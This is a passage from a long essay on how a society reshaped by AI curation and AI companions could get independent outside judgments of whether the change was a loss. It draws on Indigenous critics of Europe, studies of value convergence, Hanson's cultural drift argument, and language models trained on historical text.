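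Richardson, a citizen of Pabineau Mi'kmaq First Nation, argues that Algonquian and Iroquoian languages could not have expressed the freedom that eighteenth-century Europeans associated with Indigenous people, because it was detached from kinship and shared responsibility. This problem would remain even if Lahontan had reported honestly. Richardson also points out that Montaigne's Brazilians had complained about inequality more than a century before Adario did. The complaint may have recurred because Indigenous visitors kept noticing the same thing or because French authors kept copying one another.

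### A Samoan chief written in German

Scholars have much less doubt that the German writer Erich Scheurmann invented the eleven speeches in *The Papalagi* (1920). In them, a Samoan chief named Tuiavii describes Europe to his people. Todorov's article on the book lists some of the chief's vocabulary: shoes are a kind of canoe, houses are stone boxes and newspapers are machines for thoughts. Scheurmann claimed to be only the translator. According to WilderUtopia's *Der Papalagi*, he said the chief had never given explicit permission to publish. This probably made the book more believable, because it implied that a real chief had confided in him.

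In *Polyface in Paradise*, Alexeyeff and Kihara (2018) call the book a literary hoax and note that Scheurmann borrowed heavily from a slightly earlier book in which a fictional African, Lukanga Mukara, writes letters about Germany. Remarks that suit an African and a Samoan equally well probably came from neither. Scheurmann had visited Samoa in 1914 and 1915. Foreign traders and missionaries had been changing life there since the 1830s, and Samoans were resisting foreign rule. He left all this out, though a real chief might well have had more to say about foreign rule than about the household details in the book, such as doorbells.

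The German ethnologist Horst Cain attacked the book in 1975, but it continued to gain readers, many of them hippies and anarchists. Senft (1999), in *Weird Papalagi and a fake Samoan Chief*, notes that publishers had reprinted it several times as fact, although most Pacific scholars had long known it was a fabrication.

Yuki Kihara, a Samoan artist, answered Scheurmann in 2016 with a work that has the same title as his book. She dressed a German couple who had lived in Samoa for twenty-five years in the ceremonial clothing of high-ranking Samoans, then filmed them standing in a supermarket and other busy places in Apia, the capital. Some shoppers squeezed past them and others took selfies.

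### Kopenawa and the Kogi

A genuine verdict can sound a lot like a fake one. *The Falling Sky* (Kopenawa and Albert, 2013) presents the life and opinions of Davi Kopenawa, a shaman of the Yanomami, who live in the forest on both sides of the border between Brazil and Venezuela. Kopenawa calls paper "image skins" and white people "the People of Merchandise", and one chapter is titled "Stone Houses". The book differs from Scheurmann's in how it came about, but a suspicious reader could easily take this language for another fake like his.

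Bruce Albert, a French anthropologist, began fieldwork among the Yanomami in 1975 and speaks one of their languages. He recorded Kopenawa in that language, then transcribed, translated, arranged and edited the recordings. The sessions ran from 1989 to the early 2000s, according to LSE's *Book Review* (2014). Kopenawa wanted the largest possible audience, but he set the condition that if Albert took his words, he must not destroy them. In a statement that Brazzil quotes, Kopenawa called the book "a message for the non-Indians".

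Albert still had a lot of influence over the message. He organised the material and wrote it in French, so Kopenawa, who speaks Yanomami and Portuguese, presumably could not check the first edition line by line. Clarke describes the result as a "singular yet composite voice" in *Catching The Falling Sky*. Albert was also a political ally of Kopenawa and helped found an organisation that campaigned with him for fourteen years until Brazil recognised the Yanomami territory in 1992, so readers can expect the book to argue for that cause.

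Kopenawa knew the society he was judging well. Missionaries gave him his first name and taught him to write, and he lost most of his relatives to measles that a pastor's daughter had brought. As an adolescent he took a government job and tried to "become a white man", but he caught tuberculosis. He later worked as an interpreter and visited Europe and the United States. He had therefore tried white people's way of life before he condemned their attachment to goods, like the newcomer who lives in the exposed society for years and still objects. His losses may have inclined him to condemn white people anyway, though the epidemics were also part of his testimony.

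The Kogi, who live in the Sierra Nevada de Santa Marta in northern Colombia, used film to warn the rest of humanity, whom they call the Younger Brother, that it was ruining the earth. Their priests, the mamas, let the British film-maker Alan Ereira make a BBC documentary, *From the Heart of the World* (1990), and then asked outsiders to stay away. About two decades later they decided that the Younger Brother had not listened, and worked with Ereira again on *Aluna* (2012), in which they lay out a long gold thread to show how places on the coast and in the mountains are connected.

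The mamas chose when to speak and what to warn about, while Ereira made the films for viewers who knew nothing about the Kogi. The mamas had much more control than Kandiaronk had over Adario, so the films are better evidence of what the mamas think, though not of whether they are right about the earth. Indigenous film-makers from the Sierra, including Kogi, have also formed their own collective, Zhigoneshi, and do the filming themselves.

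### Critics who say what the host believes

Even an honest translator can mislead people by choosing whom to translate. Suppose an editor in the exposed society asks twenty neighbours about the decline of the old friendships and prints the answer of one who calls it a loss. As in the earlier table, each neighbour has a 0.7 chance of saying "loss" if the decline was a loss and a 0.5 chance if it was not. The chance that at least one of the twenty says "loss" is above 99.99 percent in both cases, so the printed answer leaves the odds almost unchanged. With five neighbours to choose from, the printed answer would multiply the odds of a loss by 1.03, compared with 1.4 if the editor had asked only one neighbour.

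The editor could instead print all twenty answers, since a single quotation doesn't show readers how many neighbours said "loss". If the neighbours' errors are unrelated, a starting probability of 50 percent rises to about 84 percent when 14 of them say "loss" and falls to about 15 percent when only 10 do.

Bell suggests why some critics appeal to editors more than others. When a Western author puts Western criticism in an Indigenous speaker's mouth, the language is familiar and the author knows what the audience will respond to. Genuinely Indigenous criticism can seem strange and difficult. An author can also choose a people that suits the argument. The Natchez of the lower Mississippi had rulers called Suns, who reminded French colonists of their own Sun King, so a defender of absolute monarchy could have picked a Natchez as the wise foreigner instead of a Wendat.

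Selection can also happen within a single book. Kopenawa says that shamans hold up the sky and that it will fall when the last of them dies. In a foreword to *The Falling Sky*, the French scholar Jean Malaurie interprets the falling sky as Kopenawa's name for ecological collapse. That reading leaves out the shamans, and it makes Kopenawa an easier ally for European environmentalists.

The best remedy is to choose the outsiders before hearing them, perhaps by lot, and to publish everything they say.

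### Outsiders treated as people of the past

In *Time and the Other* (1983), the anthropologist Johannes Fabian argued that anthropologists talk with people in the field as contemporaries but then write about them as if they belonged to an earlier age. He called this the "denial of coevalness", meaning a refusal to admit that writer and subject share the same time. Writers do this openly when they call people "primitive", and less obviously when they describe a village but leave out its radios.

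Scheurmann offered Europeans the opinions of "a man who is still closely bound to nature", as a 2020 blog post on *The Papalagi* quotes him. The word "still" puts Samoans at a stage that Germans had supposedly left behind. This makes a critic sound wise but also makes the criticism easy to dismiss. On Graeber and Wengrow's account, which the historian Daniel Richter summarises in Commonplace, Enlightenment thinkers answered critics like Kandiaronk by saying that Europeans had once lived that way too and had since moved on.

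People who consult less-exposed communities can easily make the same mistake. The neighbours in the friendship case have changed too, with new schools, new quarrels and perhaps better telephones, so they are not the same as the exposed society was twenty years ago. Even researchers who use them as a comparison group do not assume that they stayed the same.

Fabian's charge is a good reason to describe outsiders as they live now, but not to stop asking them what they think. Richardson quotes the Mohawk anthropologist Audra Simpson, who writes that when Indigenous people speak for themselves they interrupt "anthropological portraits of timelessness". Kopenawa does this whenever he mentions his job as an interpreter.

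### When the outsiders disagree

Outsiders also argue about who may speak for them. Art critics and Samoans living in New Zealand praised Kihara's work, but people in Samoa objected to its use of ceremonial dress. The Marubo had two rival associations. Indigenous scholars disagree about Adario. Mann, who is of Seneca descent, accepts the dialogues as authentic, Richardson doubts them, and the Wendat historian Georges Sioui welcomes Adario as a mixture of Lahontan and Wendat thought. The Yanomami in Brazil number about 16,000 and live in some 230 local groups, so no one man can know what all of them think of Paris.

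An outside community can have a verdict to report even if some of its members disagree. Otherwise the exposed society would have no view of its own friendships, since up to 15 percent of its members do not share the majority's. A speaker's authority matters more for some purposes than for others. Kopenawa needed his people's support when he campaigned for Yanomami land, but as a witness he needs no one's permission to describe what he saw in a European city. If he says that the Yanomami in general despise merchandise, a reader can fairly ask how many of them he has consulted.

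One weakness of the Kogi films is that they mostly present the mamas, who are men, so viewers learn much less about what Kogi women or teenagers think of the Younger Brother.

Disagreement among outsiders can be reassuring. If twenty neighbours all regret the loss of the old friendships in the same words, they have probably been talking to each other or to the same interpreter. The regret is more convincing when some of the neighbours say they would gladly get rid of an argumentative friend or two.

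### Testing a reported verdict

Most readers will never meet the outsiders, but they can ask whether the speakers had a chance to correct the text. Kandiaronk was dead and could not correct his words, and nobody could correct Tuiavii's speeches on his behalf. A chatbot that speaks for an absent community has the same fault unless someone from the community checks its answers. Albert's recordings at least allow another speaker of the language to compare the book with what Kopenawa said. A newspaper in the exposed society could, at little expense, read its article to the neighbours in their own language and print their objections.

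Readers can also check whether a report includes any praise. Most people who know a foreign society well like something about it, so if a report only condemns, an editor may have cut the praise. The report may also be the honest opinion of someone whom that society has treated very badly. Finding praise is weaker evidence than finding none, because a forger can easily add some.

It helps to know whether the reporter looked for dissenters and what those dissenters said. If every neighbour in the article agrees, the reporter should say how many people declined to talk and who suggested the interviewees.

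Details that are of no use to the reporter are a good sign that an outsider's words are genuine. Montaigne had little to gain from mentioning the captain's paths through the woods, and an author inventing an ally for European environmentalists would probably not have included the claim that the sky depends on shamans. Tuiavii's remarks, by contrast, nearly all support Scheurmann's complaint about Europe.

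The strongest evidence of what outsiders think comes from someone who would have preferred a different answer, as the missionaries did. In the friendship case, a company that sells AI companions might provide it. If its sales staff complain that customers across the border keep asking why anyone would want a friend who never argues, their complaint is better evidence of what the neighbours think than a column by someone who misses the old friendships.

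## Judging when every society has changed together

Suppose the sales staff eventually win those customers over. Twenty years later, people in the neighbouring country also have AI companions and find argumentative friends a strain, and so do people in every other country the exposed society might consult. They all approve of the change. But AI curation helped form all their opinions, so none of those opinions is independent of its influence.

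The exposed society could still collect many verdicts, but the earlier formula for correlated errors also applies to whole societies. Under that formula, a thousand insiders counted as about two independent judges.

| Societies consulted | Correlation between their errors | Unrelated judges they are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 5.3 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| 200 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
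| 9, plus 1 with unrelated errors | 0.9 among the 9 | 2.1 |

At a correlation of 0.9, a tenth society like the other nine adds about a thousandth of an independent judge, while an independent society adds a whole one. To get that benefit, the exposed society would have to give the independent verdict about as much weight as the other nine combined. A simple average of all ten would give the nine similar societies nine-tenths of the weight and be equivalent to only 1.3 independent judges.

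Even these figures hold only if at least some of the societies would have approved of a loss less readily than of an improvement. Researchers would also no longer have a less-exposed country to use as a comparison group.

Societies that share an influence may still make different mistakes. The same video feed might make people in one country impatient with old friends and people in another nostalgic for them. So it matters whether the societies' values are becoming more alike.

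### Evidence on convergence

Some social scientists expected countries to adopt the values of Western democracies as they modernised. Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev tested this in 2024 using surveys of 406,185 people in 76 countries, taken between 1981 and 2022. Across 40 questions, the countries' values moved further apart. Some of the largest divergences were over whether homosexuality and euthanasia can be justified, and how important it is for children to be obedient. The economist Robin Hanson summarises these results in *World Value Drift*.

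Wealth did not affect values the same way everywhere. Wealth per person grew similarly in Canada and Hong Kong between 2000 and 2020. According to *Are the world's cultures growing apart?* (2024), acceptance of homosexuality rose faster in Canada than in Hong Kong. The importance people placed on teaching children to work hard fell in Canada and rose in Hong Kong.

A widening gap between two societies does not show that they are changing independently. If a new medium moves opinion by 30 points in one country and by 10 points in the same direction in another, the gap between them can grow by 20 points. Movement in opposite directions, as with views on hard work, is better evidence that something local is shaping people's values.

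Jackson and Medvedev also found that countries close to each other had become more alike while the world as a whole diverged. This is a problem for the friendship case, because the shared language and history that make the neighbouring country a good judge of the exposed society also make it likely to change in the same way. The values of a country on another continent may stay independent for longer, but its people will know less about the society they are judging.

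The data end in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out, so they cannot show how chatbots have affected values. The World Values Survey, which uses the same questions in many countries, scheduled its eighth wave for 2024 to 2026. Researchers should be able to compare those answers with answers from the years before chatbots, but much else has happened since 2022, so any differences could have other causes.

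Experiments suggest that AI assistance makes writing more similar across cultures. In 2025, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha reported that when people in India and the United States wrote with AI suggestions, the Indian participants' writing moved towards Western styles. This does not necessarily mean their values changed, since someone can accept a suggested sentence without changing their mind. But if everyone writes with the same few assistants, readers will see fewer signs of the differences that remain, and may conclude that nobody else holds the old views.

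In *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, Rios-Sialer (2026) argues that language models overproduce the most common patterns in their training data, and that later training meant to make them safe and helpful reduces variety further. In one experiment, Rios-Sialer asked an older model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, for a love story about a nurse. It usually wrote about a woman in a relationship with a man. Even when the story already included the words "nurse and his partner", the model sometimes twisted the plot to make the nurse a woman. Rios-Sialer fears that many small losses of variety like this will gradually leave people less able to imagine alternatives, but the experiment didn't measure the stories' effects on readers.

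Personal AI assistants could also slow convergence by pulling people back towards their own past values. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) models a population in which everyone has an assistant that keeps a running estimate of its user's values. Users' values change through random exploration, the average views of the people nearby, feedback from the wider world, and a pull towards the assistant's estimate.

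Suppose a woman's values shift by one point a month, and each month her assistant corrects a tenth of the gap between its estimate and her values. The estimate will settle about ten points behind her, so the assistant will keep drawing her back towards what she valued ten months ago. Tomašev and colleagues worry about this because conditions may have changed since then. They describe a "trust trap" in which the user and the assistant agree so well that the user keeps relying on it, though both have lost touch with the world around them.

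By the same logic, assistants could help communities keep their differences, while strong social ties could erode them. But the basic equations assume that an assistant has no leanings of its own. If real assistants all lean the same way, as the models in the earlier value experiment did, they could hold each user back and still push everyone in that direction.

### Communities sealed off by AI

AI could make it much easier for a community to isolate itself from the rest of the world. Parents who want this today have to vet every book and film, find suitable textbooks and live near families who agree with them. Their children may grow up without the qualifications to earn a living elsewhere. An AI system could write a library of novels that fit the community's beliefs, teach advanced mathematics without mentioning evolution, and check every message a child receives. If machines also did most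 of the work and everyone shared the proceeds, isolation would cost a family very little money.

The world might then contain more distinct communities than it does today, even if most countries had converged. But a group behind an AI filter, though separate from the mainstream, could be more exposed to AI than the society outside, because AI systems would choose or write nearly everything its children read. By contrast, a Haredi family with a kosher phone has a device approved by rabbis and books written by people.

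The sealed group's verdict would also depend on what its leaders had told the system to do. If they had asked it to strengthen members' loyalty, members would probably see life outside as a steady decline, whatever was happening there. Ten rival sects using the same company's model might disagree about God and still share the model's faults. For instance, all ten might have raised children who expect a patient, agreeable answer to every question and would see nothing odd in a society where friends no longer argued.

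A community is much closer to the Amish if it uses its filtering software only to block things and otherwise relies on old books and on one another.

### Lévi-Strauss, Geertz and Rorty on distance

Anthropologists were arguing about whether cultures need distance from each other long before AI curation. In 1971 UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education and culture, asked the French anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss to open its year against racism with a public lecture. In the lecture, "Race and Culture", he defended a moderate preference for one's own way of life. UNESCO had expected him to repeat a pamphlet he had written for it twenty years earlier.

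Geertz (1985), in *The Uses of Diversity*, quotes Lévi-Strauss's argument at length before attacking it. Lévi-Strauss held that people loyal to some values are bound to be partly insensitive to others. He thought this gave them no right to oppress anyone, but that they need not be ashamed of it, because creating anything new requires "a certain deafness to the appeal of other values". He thought the most creative periods were those in which distant peoples communicated enough to stimulate each other, but not so often or so quickly that they became the same.

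Lévi-Strauss compared cultures to trains. Passengers can see well into a train that runs alongside theirs at a similar speed, but one going the other way is a blur. He was concerned with creativity, but the comparison also fits value drift. Two societies that are drifting together can see each other in detail, but each will think the other's values are not changing. A society moving in the opposite direction would notice the change at once, but could not make out the disagreements within the other two.

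Decades later, in *Unesco at 60*, Lévi-Strauss (2007) was a little more hopeful. He still held that cultures become distinct only through long periods of relative isolation and limited exchange, much as species do. But he recalled the International Gothic style of around 1400, when for some decades trade and collecting made European paintings so alike that it was almost impossible to tell where one came from. The Flemish and Italian schools, which he considered the most sharply contrasting in Western art, both grew out of that uniformity while staying in contact. He hoped that globalisation might likewise be producing new differences that nobody could yet see.

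If he was right, a world without outsiders might eventually produce new ones. But they would also descend from the uniform period, so they would be poor judges of what had disappeared during it. For example, a Flemish painter in 1450 could tell an Italian painter a lot about oil paint, but neither had grown up before International Gothic, so neither could remember what that style had replaced.

Geertz, an American anthropologist who had worked in Indonesia and Morocco, thought Lévi-Strauss was longing for a world that no longer existed. Geertz agreed that the contrasts between cultures were softening, but thought people were mixing more than they were coming to agree. In his view, serious differences now turned up within societies, among people who met at the greengrocer's or the bank.

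Geertz's main example is a dialysis programme in the south-western United States. A Native American man who had a place on one of the scarce machines refused to stop drinking, which made the treatment less effective. The young doctors, mostly from medical schools in the north-east, thought that other patients in the queue would make better use of the machine. The man kept every appointment, went on drinking and died after several years. Geertz thought that neither side had any grasp of what it was like to be the other, and that more relativism, neutrality or loyalty to one's own culture would not have helped. For him, the aim is to learn to "grasp what we cannot embrace".

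On this view, an exposed society that has run out of foreign outsiders should look for outsiders within its own neighbourhoods. That is good advice as long as people there have lived differently, as the patient and his doctors had. But two neighbours can follow different religions and cook different food after using the same assistants since childhood. They would have plenty to explain to each other, but their ideas about friendship could still have drifted in the same direction.

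Geertz's other target was the American philosopher Richard Rorty, who had written that a liberal society "need be responsible only to its own traditions". Rorty replied in *On Ethnocentrism* (1986) that those traditions already include a suspicion of narrow-mindedness. He said liberal societies employ anthropologists, novelists and journalists to draw attention to overlooked people, and officials to see that everyone gets equal treatment. He thought the dialysis programme had worked as it should, because the man got his turn on the same terms as anyone else and the doctors did not have to understand him.

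Geertz said that the world was coming to resemble a Kuwaiti bazaar more than an English gentlemen's club. Rorty wanted a bazaar surrounded by private clubs. People who cannot bear each other's beliefs would trade politely all day and then go home to those who share their own.

Rorty's view gives the exposed society in the friendship case about as good a defence as it could get, since its members may negotiate well with opponents at work and spend their evenings with people they find agreeable. His view is also the least affected when outsiders disappear, because he never thought a society needed their verdict. But a habit of self-suspicion can drift like any other habit. People who no longer have dinner with anyone who disagrees with them may also stop wondering whether they are missing something.

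### Hanson's world monoculture

Hanson thinks convergence threatens natural selection among cultures as well as the supply of outside judges. *Our Big Oops* argues that this selection has made humanity successful but no longer works. It is close to the guardrail that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Hanson compares it to steering a car. Selection can keep cultures on the road only if there are many of them, mistakes do serious harm, the road does not bend too fast, and the cultures do not swerve much by themselves.

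He thinks these conditions held three hundred years ago. Hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures lived close to starvation and changed reluctantly, and when one went wrong, its neighbours soon replaced it. Since then, nation states have merged the peasant cultures into a few hundred, and a worldwide elite has largely merged those into one. The world economy now doubles in less than twenty years, and activists deliberately change customs, mostly without considering whether the new ones will last. Wealth, health and peace keep failing cultures alive. The main remaining pressure is that some groups have more children than others, which takes centuries to have an effect.

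The survey evidence of divergence seems to contradict the idea of a single world culture. Hanson told Ivan, in *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*, that variety in food, clothes and holidays is shallow, and that the differences that matter are in things like marriage and family size. But attitudes to homosexuality and to children's obedience, which are hardly shallow, are among those that diverged most. His better reply is that even if the world still has ten deeply different cultures, that is very few compared with hundreds of thousands.

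Hanson forecasts that population will peak and fall, innovation will slow to a stop, and small, insular, fertile religious groups will inherit the world. His examples are the Amish and the Haredim, whose numbers he says double every twenty years. At that rate, today's roughly 400,000 Amish would grow to about 410 million in two centuries and 13 billion in three. But the forecast is very sensitive to the rate. If enough young people left to stretch the doubling time to thirty years, there would be only about 41 million Amish after two centuries.

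A population that large would also have to live differently. Hundreds of millions of Amish would need factories, hospitals and probably an army. Hanson expects the victors to grow rich, form a monoculture of their own and start drifting. They might well look back on the present age as one of great loss, but their opinion would come much too late to help anyone alive today.

Ivan raises further doubts in *Considerations on Cultural Drift*. The prediction about innovation relies on models that tie new ideas to population. Charles Jones, the economist whose paper Hanson cites, says its results "are not a forecast". Ivan points out that schools, research institutes and machines can make up for a smaller population. Hanson doubts that sufficiently cheap human-level AI will arrive in time, but AI systems already do original research, so this part of the argument looks weaker than it did.

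Hanson's standard for a loss is unusual because a culture that dies out fails it, however much its members approved of their culture. The exposed society would not need outsiders to tell it that it was dying out. But survival is a poor measure of worth. A village where wives accept beatings may have more children than one where they do not, and hardly anyone would conclude that the first village has better customs. The test also does not count the loss of the old friendships unless that loss affects how many children people have.

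*Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, a post on a discussion forum, asks from whose point of view the drift is a problem. Hanson urges people to look at their culture from outside, but the losses he fears, such as less liberty and innovation, are losses by his own culture's standards. If the Amish replaced that culture, selection would be working normally. Hanson replied that people do value things a successor culture would throw away, and that the outside view is only meant to show them the threat. That is a reasonable answer, but it means his theory predicts what may disappear, while he relies on his own values to judge whether it matters.

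He has no easy remedy. He thinks splitting the world into many insular groups would help, but it would be hard to enforce and would slow innovation. Ivan considered paying for odd new communities and concluded that their children would join the mainstream unless the groups were very closed, and that voters would never agree to subsidise cults. Ivan suggests building monasteries, the traditional way to preserve the habit of seeking truth through a long decline.

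### The recorded judgments of past people

Writers who died before the change are the most independent witnesses available, because it could not have influenced them. In *Laelius*, his dialogue on friendship from 44 BC, Cicero writes that friends must give and accept frank criticism and that nothing harms friendship more than flattery. Defenders of the old society could quote him against AI companions. But he also defines friendship as agreement on all matters human and divine, joined with goodwill and affection, and the exposed society could quote that definition in its own favor.

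Unlike Cicero, a living neighbour could explain how the two passages fit together, and whether a friend who votes for the other side is giving frank criticism or no longer agrees. Cicero also did not know what it is like to have a patient companion at three in the morning. Past writers are unrepresentative too. Most were men who could afford to write, and we know much less about what their wives and slaves thought of the dinners.

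Records are also useful only if people can understand them. On the coast of British Columbia, Lévi-Strauss met a young Kwakwaka'wakw man who wanted to learn his people's traditional carving. He had grown up away from their reserve, and told Lévi-Strauss that he would have to start by learning the language. About thirty years later, their chief wrote to say that barely 200 people still spoke it. If the last speakers die, the carvings will remain in museums, but much of what they meant to their makers will be harder to recover. Similarly, a society may keep its old novels long after readers stop understanding why the heroes tolerate each other. On Williams's view, the old way of life might by then no longer be a real option, in which case there would be no point in judging it.

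A society that expects to change can improve the record beforehand. Before AI companions become common, it could ask a few thousand people which of their friendships they value, what they give up for them, and what would persuade them that ending them was an improvement. This would partly overcome the difficulty, mentioned earlier, that nobody can ask the old society what it thinks of the new one's reasons. If many people had answered, "I would stop if I found out that my wife hated cooking for them", their grandchildren could check whether that was what happened, although they could not do this for reasons that nobody had thought of.

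Even a perfect record would not settle how much the past should count. Tomašev and colleagues cite the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, who proposes that a person whose values change should decide by a weighted combination of past, present and expected future values. In the friendship case, leaving out the future, this means combining the at most 20 percent of the old society who would not have objected with the 85 percent who now approve. Equal weights give at most 52.5 percent approval, and giving the past a weight of only a quarter raises the maximum to about 69 percent. The result depends largely on the weights, which present-day people would have to choose.

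### Language models trained on old text

A language model trained on old text can answer questions that people of the time were never asked. In the ProgressGym project (2024), Tianyi Qiu and colleagues built 18 models from texts spanning the thirteenth to the twenty-first centuries. They wanted to help AI systems keep up with moral change and avoid locking in the values of one period. But they started with modern models and trained them further on the older texts, so present-day attitudes may still influence the answers. The later Ranke-4B models were trained from scratch on text from before a fixed date, such as 1913.

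If the dating is accurate, AI curation has not shaped the source material for a model of this kind. But modern people choose which archives to use, and they have to train the model to hold a conversation, which can introduce modern manners. A thousand answers from the same model are also little better as evidence than one, because they share all its errors. Separate models built from Indian newspapers, Russian letters and American sermons would provide better evidence than one very large model built from whatever the libraries had scanned.

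A model trained on text from 1913 has no information about anything its sources left out, including AI companions, so someone has to describe them before it can judge them. The model will probably give a different answer if they are described as "a machine that flatters lonely people" than as "a patient friend for those who have none", and the person who writes the description already lives in the changed society. The model also lacks what the writers of the old texts learned from decades of friendship, except for what they wrote down.

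Researchers could test how far to trust these answers by withholding a collection of diaries from 1913 from the model, asking it what people of the time thought about the telephone or the motor car, and comparing its answers with the diaries. A model that did well would be a useful guide to what people thought in the past, but its answers wouldn't show whether those views were right. Many people in 1913 supported empire and opposed votes for women.

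### Communities kept apart on purpose

Living people who stay apart can notice things that nobody asked about and can change their minds. Chad Whitacre, an American programmer, gave up technology in 2026. *I Am Retiring from Tech to Live Offline* (Willison, 2026) reproduces part of his typewritten letter. He plans to live as an "AI Amish", with a car and electric light but no internet, aiming for life as it was in 1980, not 1780. He praises the Amish and the islanders who drive visitors away, apparently the people of North Sentinel, for doing everyone else a favour by "preserving a way of life we may need again someday".

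Whitacre has some of the knowledge that the islanders lack. Before giving up AI, the programmer spent more than twelve hours a day for three days with a coding agent, and then felt as if another "person" were sharing the same inner monologue. Whitacre is a valuable witness to that experience, but someone who leaves a society out of dislike for it has already judged it. A whole town of such people would probably call almost any later change outside a loss, so their agreement would add very little evidence that the change was bad.

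The founders' children would not have chosen the town out of dislike for anything, but they would never have lived the other life and would have grown up hearing that it was bad.

Children could not consent to this upbringing either, and they would bear many of its disadvantages. In a town without AI, a child might get a slower diagnosis, a worse mathematics teacher and fewer choices of work. The benefit of having an independent community would go mostly to people elsewhere. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the United States Supreme Court allowed Amish parents to take their children out of school after the eighth grade. Justice William Douglas objected that the court had considered the parents' wishes without finding out what all the children wanted, since only one of them had testified.

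The Amish have a partial answer. People join the church by baptism when they are old enough to decide, and those who leave before baptism are generally not shunned, so adult membership is much closer to consent. But a nineteen-year-old with eight years of schooling and no friends outside has fewer alternatives than one who has finished high school. A community that wanted its members to choose freely would have to pay to educate them for life outside, even though it hoped they would stay.

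Adults could take part on easier terms. Suppose 2,000 people volunteer to live for five years in towns without AI curation, and there is room for 1,000. The organisers could draw lots, pay the residents, give them ordinary medical care and let anyone leave at any time. Because all 2,000 wanted to go, comparing the residents with those who lost the draw would avoid most self-selection bias. Researchers could see whether residents began to put up with argumentative friends again, although five years is rather short for forming a long friendship. Since the residents would have grown up exposed to AI curation, the experiment would test whether the change could be undone, but would not provide the judgment of someone unaffected by it.

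Keeping other people apart so that they can serve as outside judges is much harder to defend. A government that left a poor district offline for this purpose would be depriving its poorest citizens of a useful service so that everyone else could understand themselves better. The Marubo, for example, have already used their internet connection to call for help after snakebites. People in the district could not freely consent to staying offline while the government was withholding the connection.

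The islanders of North Sentinel cannot consent to preserving their way of life as a reminder for other people's future use, because explaining the idea would require the contact they resist. The good reasons to leave them alone are their own safety and their evident wish to be left in peace. If they one day asked for medicine and telephones, a government that had protected them for their own sake would try to help, but one that valued them as the last outsiders would have a reason to refuse.
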